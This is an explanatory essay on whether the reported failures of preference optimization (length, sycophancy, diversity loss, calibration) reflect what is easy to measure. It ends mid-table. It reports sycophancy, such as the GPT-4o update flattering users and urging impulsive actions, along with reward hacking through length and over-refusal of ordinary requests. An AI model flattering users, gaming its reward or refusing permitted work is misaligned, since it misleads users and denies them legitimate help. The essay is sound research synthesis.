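# Detection bias in reports of preference-optimization failures

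## Preference optimization and its reported failures

Preference optimization trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's judgments scores highly. To make a chat assistant, a developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then fine-tunes it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then applies preference optimization, using pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2019, researchers have reported side effects of this stage, most prominently that the model's answers become longer and less varied, and that it agrees with the user more than it should.

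Length, variety and agreement are also easy to measure; measuring length takes only a word count. The reported failures may therefore reflect detection bias, which distorts the record because observers notice some kinds of failure more readily than others. If so, the familiar list describes the failures that are easy to see, and a failure that nobody has an easy test for could be just as common without being reported. Judging this requires some detail on how the training works and what exactly the list records.

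### From comparisons to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set out a three-step procedure that became a template for later work. To build a model that summarizes Reddit posts, the OpenAI team gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model and the original poster, and hired labelers to choose the better of two. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

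Step two turns the choices into a score. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The team fitted theirs with the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons that converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 percent, and a two-point gap raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts r to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ). The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would change nothing. The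 score therefore ranks answers to one prompt and has no absolute meaning.

The third step trains the language model itself, which the field calls the policy, to raise its score while paying a penalty for drifting from where it started:

maximize E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π₀'s (it is zero when they are the same). β sets how strongly this movement is penalized, so a low β means strong optimization pressure. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages collapse onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. When the answers move too far from that kind, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is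 called overoptimization.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real runs only approximate this, but the formula explains a good deal. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer one phrasing to another, and the original model uses the two equally often. The Bradley-Terry gap is then ln 1.5, about 0.41, and with β at 0.1 the solution picks the majority's phrasing by odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or roughly 98 percent of the time. A mild majority taste has become a near-fixed habit. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version and draws two consequences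 from it: less varied answers, and poorer calibration, meaning a worse match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It solves the formula above for r and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO aims at the same optimum, so it does not avoid side effects that come from the objective itself.

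The exact solution also gives a rule for when a side effect appears. Take any property g that an answer can have more or less of. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training changes the average of g on prompt x by

Cov( g, exp(r / β) ) / Z(x)

where the covariance runs over the original model's answers (they write β for what is 1/β above). Under weak pressure this is close to Cov(g, r) / β. So a property becomes more common when answers that have it tend to score higher than answers that lack it, for whatever reason. For a yes-or-no property the shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's answers that have it; a habit that is already nearly universal, or nearly absent, barely moves. Shapira and colleagues apply all this to agreement with users' false beliefs, but g can be anything: word count, bullet points,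 unearned confidence, a political slant. Nothing in the mathematics limits the list to three items or determines which should top it.

### The reports, by date

A degradation is a loss of quality that preference optimization causes relative to the model just before that stage. Six kinds recur in the literature, and the earliest reports are now old.

- 2019, persuasive errors, in an early form. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarizers on 60,000 comparisons and got models that copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers rated the results very highly. The researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple heuristics on which the labelers relied.
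- 2020, length. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their models had learned to write longer summaries, even though they had kept only posts whose human-written summary ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (word fragments). Controlling for length cut the preference for the model's summaries over the human ones by about 5 percent, to roughly 65 percent for the larger model. Length differences accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over its purely supervised counterpart.
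- 2022, lost benchmark skills. The usual reference is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which applied RLHF to GPT-3 across a broad range of written instructions.
- 2022, sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo the views their users state. Sharma and colleagues later found that people and reward models alike often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.
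- 2023, reduced diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues and Padmakumar and He, both from that year, among its sources for the loss. The worry is older: the 2020 summarization team already had the KL penalty in place partly to prevent it.
- 2023, poorer calibration. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 among its sources for harm to diversity and calibration.

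Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed most of these effects in finished models but cast doubt on where they come from. Sycophancy is the clearest case. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage, testing every checkpoint. By the end of SFT, before any preference training, each model's score was already at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, the score stayed flat or fell, which is not degradation by the definition above.

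Yang and colleagues acknowledge a major weakness in that result. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from bigger models that had themselves gone through preference training, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy from them. The models are also small, at three to eight billion parameters. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did, which is the kind of bias the covariance rule requires. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. The mechanism looks sound, but it is much less clear how much of a released model's sycophancy it accounts for.

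Diversity has a similar history. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from one of the same families, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version that reasons at length before answering, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4 percent. In the version that answers directly, SFT removed 38 percent and DPO another 23 percent. The reasoning version had learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, which the researchers consider the likely reason for the difference. Some of the drop in diversity is harmless, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. Among correct answers alone, 38 percent of the drop remained on one coding benchmark and 83 percent on a test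 of following formatting instructions.

Training can reduce the diversity of a model's answers even without human preferences. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained models on mathematics with an automatic checker as the only source of reward. The trained models produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained model did in the same number of attempts, even on problems the model had not yet solved.

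*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration, but attributes part of the harm to the chat format: a tuned model is markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own output than when the user supplies it. The loss of benchmark skills may be the effect that has shrunk most, at least under a careful recipe. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon pipeline that puts RLHF last, on the grounds that its reward is the easiest to game. During that stage, win rates on two tests of open-ended answers rose from 83.1 to 89.1 and from 38.6 to 53.0. Of three search benchmarks, one stayed at 51.1, one went from 37.2 to 37.1, and one fell from 54.0 to 51.4. These results come from one run and three closely related benchmarks, so a larger loss elsewhere remains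 possible.

### Attributes and domains

Length, variety and agreement are all easy to measure, and all are attributes, meaning properties that an answer can have whatever its subject. A medical answer can be too long, and so can a poem. Coding, medicine and politics are domains, meaning kinds of task or question. Which attribute researchers report first is therefore a separate question from which domain degrades first. The dated list is almost entirely about attributes, and only the lost benchmark skills offer some evidence about domains.

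The limited evidence on domains does not show a consistent order in how they are affected. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scores small models by task category before and after several training methods. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, lowered SmolLM-3B's coding score from 4.75 to 3.75 and raised its reasoning score from 5.35 to 6.35. On Llama-3.2-3B, PPO raised the coding score slightly, from 4.80 to 5.05, and lowered the writing and role-play scores.

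Attributes and domains also interact. DPO made Tülu 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, 7.2 points more likely to side with a user's stated opinion, and most of that increase came from philosophy questions, which SFT had barely affected. In the OLMo 3 reasoning line, SFT left 36 percent of the original diversity on simple arithmetic word problems and 54 percent on harder geometry. The covariance rule would predict this sort of unevenness because it applies prompt by prompt, and agreement may score well in one kind of conversation and badly in another. A complete account would cover every combination of attribute and domain, but published studies cover only a few.

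### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that length or sycophancy "comes first" may mean that it was reported first, that it is reported most often, or that it appears earliest in training.

The failures listed above are in order of publication, which fits slightly poorly with the idea that problems that take little effort to measure are reported first. Researchers found the 2019 problem only by reading the summaries and disagreeing with their own labelers, which is slow work. But one case is weak evidence, and Ziegler and colleagues offered it only as a suspicion. Publication dates also depend on which systems existed to study. The 2019 and 2020 systems continued passages of text and summarized posts. They didn't hold conversations, so they had no user to flatter.

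It is commonly claimed that some failures are reported more often than others, but there seems to be no count behind the claim. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score was meant to reward). Their experiments on length show that the effect is real, but not how it compares with others. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, had enough material for a tally, 373 primary studies, but deliberately compared the evidence instead of counting votes. Which failures get the most attention also changes with events. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, recalls that the loudest complaint in 2023 was over-refusal, as when Llama 2's chat model would not explain how to kill a Linux process.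 That complaint faded as developers adjusted their data. In April 2025, sycophancy drew attention after an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be a god that this was "incredibly powerful".

The order in which failures appear during training is the only one of these that concerns the models themselves, and establishing it requires measurements at many points in a run. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking precisely, as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exhibit it. The same starting model can reach onset at very different times under different training recipes, and a higher initial rate of hacking does not reliably bring an earlier onset. If the same is true of length or sycophancy, there may be no order that holds across recipes.

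No published study appears to track several of the six degradations across the checkpoints of a single preference-training run. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) has a suitable design, since for each of eight model sizes it compares checkpoints from one RLHF run at steps 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, but it tests whether models avoid harmful outputs when told to. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) measures factuality, conciseness and diversity together, but it compares training methods rather than checkpoints within a run.

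The nearest substitute is a comparison of two studies. Karouzos and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested the direct-answering line of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, stage by stage.

| Checkpoint | Diversity of meaning (% of base) | Gives up a correct answer under pushback (%) | Sides with the user's stated opinion (%) | Sycophancy in personal advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 52.9 |
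| After SFT | 62 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| After DPO | 39 | 63.8 | 81.8 | 87.9 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 34 | 67.9 | 93.5 | 86.8 |

Diversity and sycophancy in advice both change most during SFT. The tendency to side with stated opinions changes most in the last stage, which uses automatically checkable rewards and no preference data. The tendency to give up correct answers falls before rising slightly. The columns use different units and prompts, so the sizes of these changes can't be compared, and a single checkpoint after DPO can't show which changed first during that stage. Until someone takes these measurements within one run, the literature establishes only the order in which the failures were reported.

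## The view that reports follow the cost of measurement

The simplest explanation of the reported ordering is that researchers report what they can afford to measure. Even if every team sensibly picks an experiment that fits its budget, the teams will together produce a lopsided record.

### The term in epidemiology

The term "detection bias" comes from epidemiology. The *Detection bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in health research, defines it as "systematic differences between groups in how outcomes are determined". For example, larger men have larger prostates, and a biopsy is more likely to miss a tumour in a large prostate, so studies can underestimate how much obesity raises the risk of prostate cancer. In another case, smokers appeared to have less of one kind of skin cancer than people who had never smoked, but they had also had fewer skin examinations.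 *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives an example caused by price, in which low-cost insurance doesn't cover a very accurate but expensive test, so doctors detect the disease at different rates in richer and poorer patients.

These examples compare one disease across groups of people, whereas the claim about language models compares several failures across the same models. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, offer a closer parallel. They rank medical outcomes by how easily detection bias can affect them. Death from any cause is the least susceptible, followed by outcomes that are hard to miss, such as major strokes and heart attacks. Headache, fatigue and anxiety are the most susceptible, because they enter the data only through what patients say. The definition of an outcome also matters. Doctors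 almost always identify diabetes that ends in an emergency, but they find symptomless diabetes only if they screen for it. On a similar scale for language models, a doubling in answer length would be among the failures least susceptible to detection bias, and a slightly slanted argument would be among the most.

### From incidence to the number of reports

The view fits in one line:

expected reports = runs × incidence × detection probability × reporting probability

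Runs are the preference-training runs that someone could have studied. Incidence is the share of those runs in which the degradation occurs. Detection probability is the chance that anyone notices the degradation if it is present, and reporting probability is the chance that whoever notices it publishes. The last two need separate terms because a company may find a fault in its own model and never mention it. *Statistics decrypted*, a guide to statistical practice, also lists detection bias and reporting bias as different problems.

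Suppose, using invented numbers, that preference optimization makes answers longer in 50 of 100 runs. Researchers notice 95 percent of those cases and report 80 percent of what they notice, which gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 38 reports. In 60 of the runs, it also makes answers more one-sided on contested questions, meaning questions on which informed people disagree and no accepted answer key exists. Researchers notice only 10 percent of these cases and report half of what they notice, which gives 100 × 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 3 reports. The more common failure therefore gets about a thirteenth as many reports. Most of the gap comes from detection, because researchers are 9.5 times as likely to notice the change in length. There is a 5 percent chance that no one reports the one-sidedness.

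Estimating incidence from reports requires knowing the two probabilities. Three reports from 100 runs are consistent with a failure that occurs in 60 runs and usually goes unnoticed, and equally consistent with one that occurs in four runs and is as easy to see as length. Reports alone give only a minimum, so having 38 accurate reports from 38 different runs means the failure occurred in at least 38 runs.

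The formula also treats its terms as independent, but they aren't, because developers fix what they can measure. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) calls length the best-studied side effect of preference optimization and cites corrections for it in both the training objective and the reward model. Such corrections make the length problem less common, but the old reports stay in the literature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that these corrections can also redirect optimization pressure towards other biases. If so, the literature could reflect actual failures even less accurately over time.

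### What each measurement takes

Length is easy to measure, because a script can count the tokens in answers that researchers have already generated. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the most prominent and easily quantifiable bias in preference pairs, and its analysis shows how an easily measured property can steer a search. In pairs that ranked an answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model above one from the 0.6-billion version, the favoured answer was longer 82 percent of the time, so length could serve as a shortcut in training. For a comparable pair of OLMo 2 models, the figure was 48 percent, and this lack of a length difference led the researchers to examine subtler properties such as bold type.

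Measuring diversity requires sampling several answers to the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen per prompt, which makes 120 pairs to compare. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, suggests why five would be too few. With five answers per condition on a single question, the standard tests detect even a large difference less than a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time takes 15 to 25 answers. A study can make up for having fewer answers per prompt by pooling many prompts, and both approaches run unattended.

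To test sycophancy, a researcher can ask a question with a known answer, vary the user's stated opinion, and count how often the model follows it, without anyone having to read the output. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two conditions with 1,200 trials each, spread over six models, and easily detected a difference of 12.8 percentage points. Using existing data can take even less work. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on about 15,000 preference comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percent.

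Having a known answer makes sycophancy easier to measure, but it also limits what a test can find. *BASIL* (2025) notes that accuracy-based tests count only switches to a wrong answer, which makes them hard to use on subjective questions, while a test that counts every change of answer may count a reasonable change of mind as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) studies only false agreement and direct praise, to keep the method clean, and acknowledges that sycophancy includes more. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) objects that such tests can overlook answers that distort a user's reasoning without containing an explicit mistake. Detection bias may therefore affect which forms of a failure are reported, as well as which failures are. Sycophancy is among the familiar failures, but mainly in the form that can be checked against a known answer.

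Judging an argument takes a lot of work because someone who knows the subject has to read the whole answer, check its claims and think about what it leaves out. A language model can do some of this, but people first have to establish that its verdicts are sound. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to detect flattering or evasive personal advice. After a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements, three annotators each labelled 750 examples to check the model's verdicts on five yes-or-no criteria, for a total of 2,250 human judgments.

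Researchers use the less expensive scoring methods more often. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3 percent used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of their scoring, 17.1 percent used a model as a judge, and 13.0 percent used human ratings. Only 1.8 percent relied on human ratings alone. These figures can't prove that cost drove the choice, because most of the benchmarks measure abilities, and exact matching is often the right way to score arithmetic. But they do show that the field has far more benchmarks for questions with an answer key than for questions without one.

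### How many answers a study needs

A study's cost also depends on how many answers it has to score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, gives a formula for this. With one answer per question from each model, it reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V / δ²

Here n is the number of answers per model, δ is the size of the change to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. The two z values correspond to the acceptable risks of error. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the power), the squared term is 7.85.

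Suppose preference optimization lengthens answers by 0.3 standard deviations. If each model answers its own random set of questions, V is 2 in squared standard deviations, and n is 7.85 × 2 / 0.09, or about 175. Now suppose preference optimization raises the share of answers with a serious error from 20 to 25 percent. V is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3475, and n is about 1,090, even if the judges never make a mistake.

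Real judges make mistakes. If they catch 70 percent of the errors and clear 80 percent of the sound answers, marking the other 20 percent as errors, they measure an error rate of 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 30 percent before training and 32.5 percent after. The measured rise is therefore half the true five-point rise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a judge's mistakes multiply any true difference by the sum of the two success rates minus one, which here is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. The rule also holds for human judges. Because the sample-size formula divides by δ², halving the difference quadruples the sample, and the noisier scores add slightly more. The study now needs about 5,390 answers per model.

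Miller recommends giving both models the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel. This increases the advantage of measuring length over relying on imperfect judges. If the two models' true scores on a question correlate at 0.5, sharing the questions halves the sample needed to measure length. With imperfect judges, it reduces the sample by only a tenth, provided their mistakes on the two answers are independent, because sharing the questions does not cancel those mistakes.

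| Change to detect | Scored by | Answers per model, separate questions | Answers per model, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length up by 0.3 standard deviations | Token count | 175 | 90 |
| Errors up from 20% to 25% | Perfect judges | 1,090 | 550 |
| Errors up from 20% to 25% | Judges who catch 70% of errors and clear 80% of sound answers | 5,390 | 4,850 |

At ten minutes an answer, judging 5,390 answers from each of two models would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of one expert's working time. Few teams will pay for that. With 290 answers per model, as in the invented example, a study has a 95 percent chance of detecting the change in length but only a 10 percent chance of detecting the rise in errors. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluations in language research used too few items, too few raters or both.

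Collecting more answers won't always help, because the calculation assumes that the judges are equally good before and after training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences in judge quality between models as a key risk in such comparisons. Suppose preference optimization also makes the errors more convincing, so that judges catch 60 percent of them instead of 70. The error rate they see after training is then 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 30 percent, the same as before, and a larger sample would not reveal the rise in errors. Lee and colleagues show how to correct for a judge's mistakes, but their method needs a set of answers whose true labels are known, and contested questions have no such set.

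By the same arithmetic, if training doubled the error rate from 20 to 40 percent, the imperfect judges would need only about 350 answers per model to detect it. Cost is therefore a good explanation of how a modest degradation could stay hidden, but a much weaker one of how a large degradation could after several teams had looked for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

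Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which tries the new model on a small number of users, those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worries were about tone and style, and they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy either, although some OpenAI researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

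The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the episode lasted about three and a half days. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and says that researchers and engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

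The launch decision fits the detection-bias view well, since OpenAI gave a good score more weight than a suspicion that nobody had measured. The rest of the episode fits less well. Researchers had been publishing sycophancy tests since 2022, and the tests were easy to run, yet OpenAI did not include one in its launch process. Ease of testing is evidently not enough, because someone also has to decide that a failure is worth looking for. OpenAI gives this kind of reason when it admits that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

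A defender of the view can reply that the cheap tests measured the wrong thing. They mostly checked whether a model would give up a known fact to please a user, whereas the April update encouraged people in their feelings and plans. A model may do one without the other. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of their eight models in personal advice, though an earlier study of the more familiar kind of sycophancy had ranked it as the most sycophantic. So it is unclear whether an off-the-shelf test would have stopped the update.

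The speed of the discovery is harder to reconcile with this view. People noticed the problem within days, without any instrument. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If only one user in a million had recognized the flattery, that would still have been 500 people. With that many users, someone is likely to notice any fault that a person can recognize in their own conversation. A slant on a contested question is much less likely to be noticed, because a user who shares the slant sees a good answer, and no user sees the thousands of other answers that lean the same way. The view therefore needs to be narrowed to say that the cost of measurement mainly affects what developers find before release and what outside researchers can document, while a conspicuous failure will become known regardless of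 that cost.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has described a more general version of the problem. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone has solved it. A problem is illegible if it is so obscure or hard to grasp that they may well deploy the system anyway. He adds that researchers and funders are likely to neglect illegible problems too. He also argues that solving legible problems can do harm, because it brings deployment forward while the illegible ones remain. The reporting formula doesn't establish this claim about strategy. But his distinction fits the April launch, because sycophancy was illegible to OpenAI when it approved the update and had become legible by the end of the weekend.

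### Whether the view can be wrong

A sceptic may object that a theory of unseen failures can't be proved wrong, because its supporters can say that any reported failure was easy to find and any unreported one was too hard to find. The objection is fair as long as nobody commits in advance to how hard each failure is to find, since anyone can then choose a detection probability that makes the formula fit.

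The view can be tested when researchers develop a new way to measure failures. If failures went unreported because no test existed, the new test should find them in models that were in use before it. A new test had a similar effect on cancer statistics. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) recounts that recorded cases of prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after doctors began screening with a blood test for a protein called PSA. Cases fell again after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening. These shifts came from changes in the amount of screening rather than in the underlying risk.

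The closest parallel for language models comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose measure doesn't require a stated belief or, for most of its criteria, a correct answer. They applied it to eight models that were already available. In response to open-ended requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for human respondents, and accepted the user's framing in 90 percent, compared with 60 percent for humans. On Reddit posts whose top comment said the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 42 percent of the time on average. Similarly, in medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) scored clinical answers against safety-critical criteria and found that the answers that won preference comparisons tended to do worse on them.

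The prediction has therefore had some success, but less than it appears from these figures. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with people, not with the same models before preference optimization, so their result doesn't show that preference optimization made the models worse. They did find that preference datasets reward the behaviour. But when Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 after each stage of training, they found that most of the rise in sycophancy in personal advice came before DPO. The older tests had missed a real failure, but preference optimization may have been a minor cause of it.

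Overdiagnosis, the detection of something harmless, is the other difficulty. Deaths from prostate cancer did not follow the swings in recorded cases, and Tancredi and colleagues cite estimates that roughly 60 percent of melanoma cases in the United States could be overdiagnosed. Similarly, a test with loose criteria will find failures in any model. Cheng and colleagues count five behaviours, including indirect language, which appeared in 87 percent of the models' answers and 20 percent of the human ones. Many readers would call some of that tact. A new finding properly supports the view only if it is connected to an outcome that doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked, such as deaths in cancer statistics. For advice, that outcome might be whether people go on to make worse decisions.

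Epidemiologists can also check the measurement method itself. Núñez and Matthews recommend a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't plausibly affect but that investigators detect in the same way as the outcome of interest. Some vaccine studies, for example, compared covid infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the first two weeks after the injection, before antibodies had formed. Any difference that early probably reflects bias. The equivalent here would be to give judges answers from two copies of a model that have had no preference training and differ only in the random seed of their supervised fine-tuning. If the judges consistently find one copy more one-sided, a similar finding about preference optimization means little.

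With those safeguards, the view is falsifiable. Researchers might build a test with a known catch rate for a failure that nobody has reported, run it on checkpoints from before and after preference training in several older models, and find that the failure became no more common. That would explain why nobody had reported it, since there was no increase to report. Several such results would be strong evidence against the view as a whole.

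On this view, reports of a failure should also jump when it becomes cheap to measure, even if the models haven't changed. Using language models as judges is already making it cheaper to score open-ended answers, though unevenly. Lee and colleagues asked when a fixed number of human labels is better used to calibrate a model judge than to score answers directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make calibration worthwhile, although the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even a small judge was accurate enough. If the view is right, new reports should come first from tasks like AlpacaEval's, and reports of failures on contested questions should be among the last to increase.

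## The view that optimization pressure and data volume set the order

The reported ordering could also be roughly correct. Length and agreement may lead the list because preference optimization changes them most, in which case the researchers who first reported them had found the largest effects.

Two claims support this reading. The first, which would explain the order among attributes, is that optimization pressure exaggerates whatever the score rewards most strongly, so damage shows up in those attributes first. The second is that a reward model should be least accurate in domains with few comparisons, so a language model trained against it should go wrong there soonest. That would explain the order among domains. The research behind these claims is mostly about overoptimization in general, and deriving an order from its results takes some extra steps.

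### Curves that rise and then fall

Measuring overoptimization with human judges takes many labels, because someone has to assess true quality at many points during optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as true quality by definition. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

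They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the language model: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more pressure, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that these curves fit well:

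best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score. α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. (This β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty of the same name.) The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they withstood more optimization pressure. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

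The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. In an invented example, two qualities of an answer each follow such a curve with α = 1, and β is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for clarity.

| Selection | d | Gain in accuracy | Gain in clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Best of 16 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Best of 147 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.43 | −0.52 | 0.95 |

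With these made-up coefficients, accuracy peaks at d = 1, or about best-of-6. Clarity peaks at d = 2, or about best-of-147, by which point accuracy has fallen back to its starting level. Optimization pressure alone can therefore produce a real order of failures, even without measurement bias. A single score that averaged the two qualities would peak at about best-of-15, well after accuracy had begun to fall. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is far more sensitive to β. The same coefficients would put the accuracy peak at about d = 2.7 and the clarity peak at about d = 20.

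Gao and colleagues fitted curves to one overall gold score, so giving each quality its own curve is an extrapolation. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and KL divergence can increase greatly without affecting the proxy or the gold score. An order established with one method at a given KL divergence may therefore not hold for another.

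### Length as the main route to reward

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example to explain the downturn. If the longer answer is always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimization makes answers longer than any in the data, to a point where more words no longer help. The team had seen this in related experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Under their assumptions, random errors in the proxy could not cause a downturn by themselves. They would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

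In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. They then ran PPO again, replacing the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. L was 156, 250 or 120, depending on the dataset.

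| | WebGPT (long answers, human labels) | Stack (technical answers, upvotes) | RLCD (conversation, synthetic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
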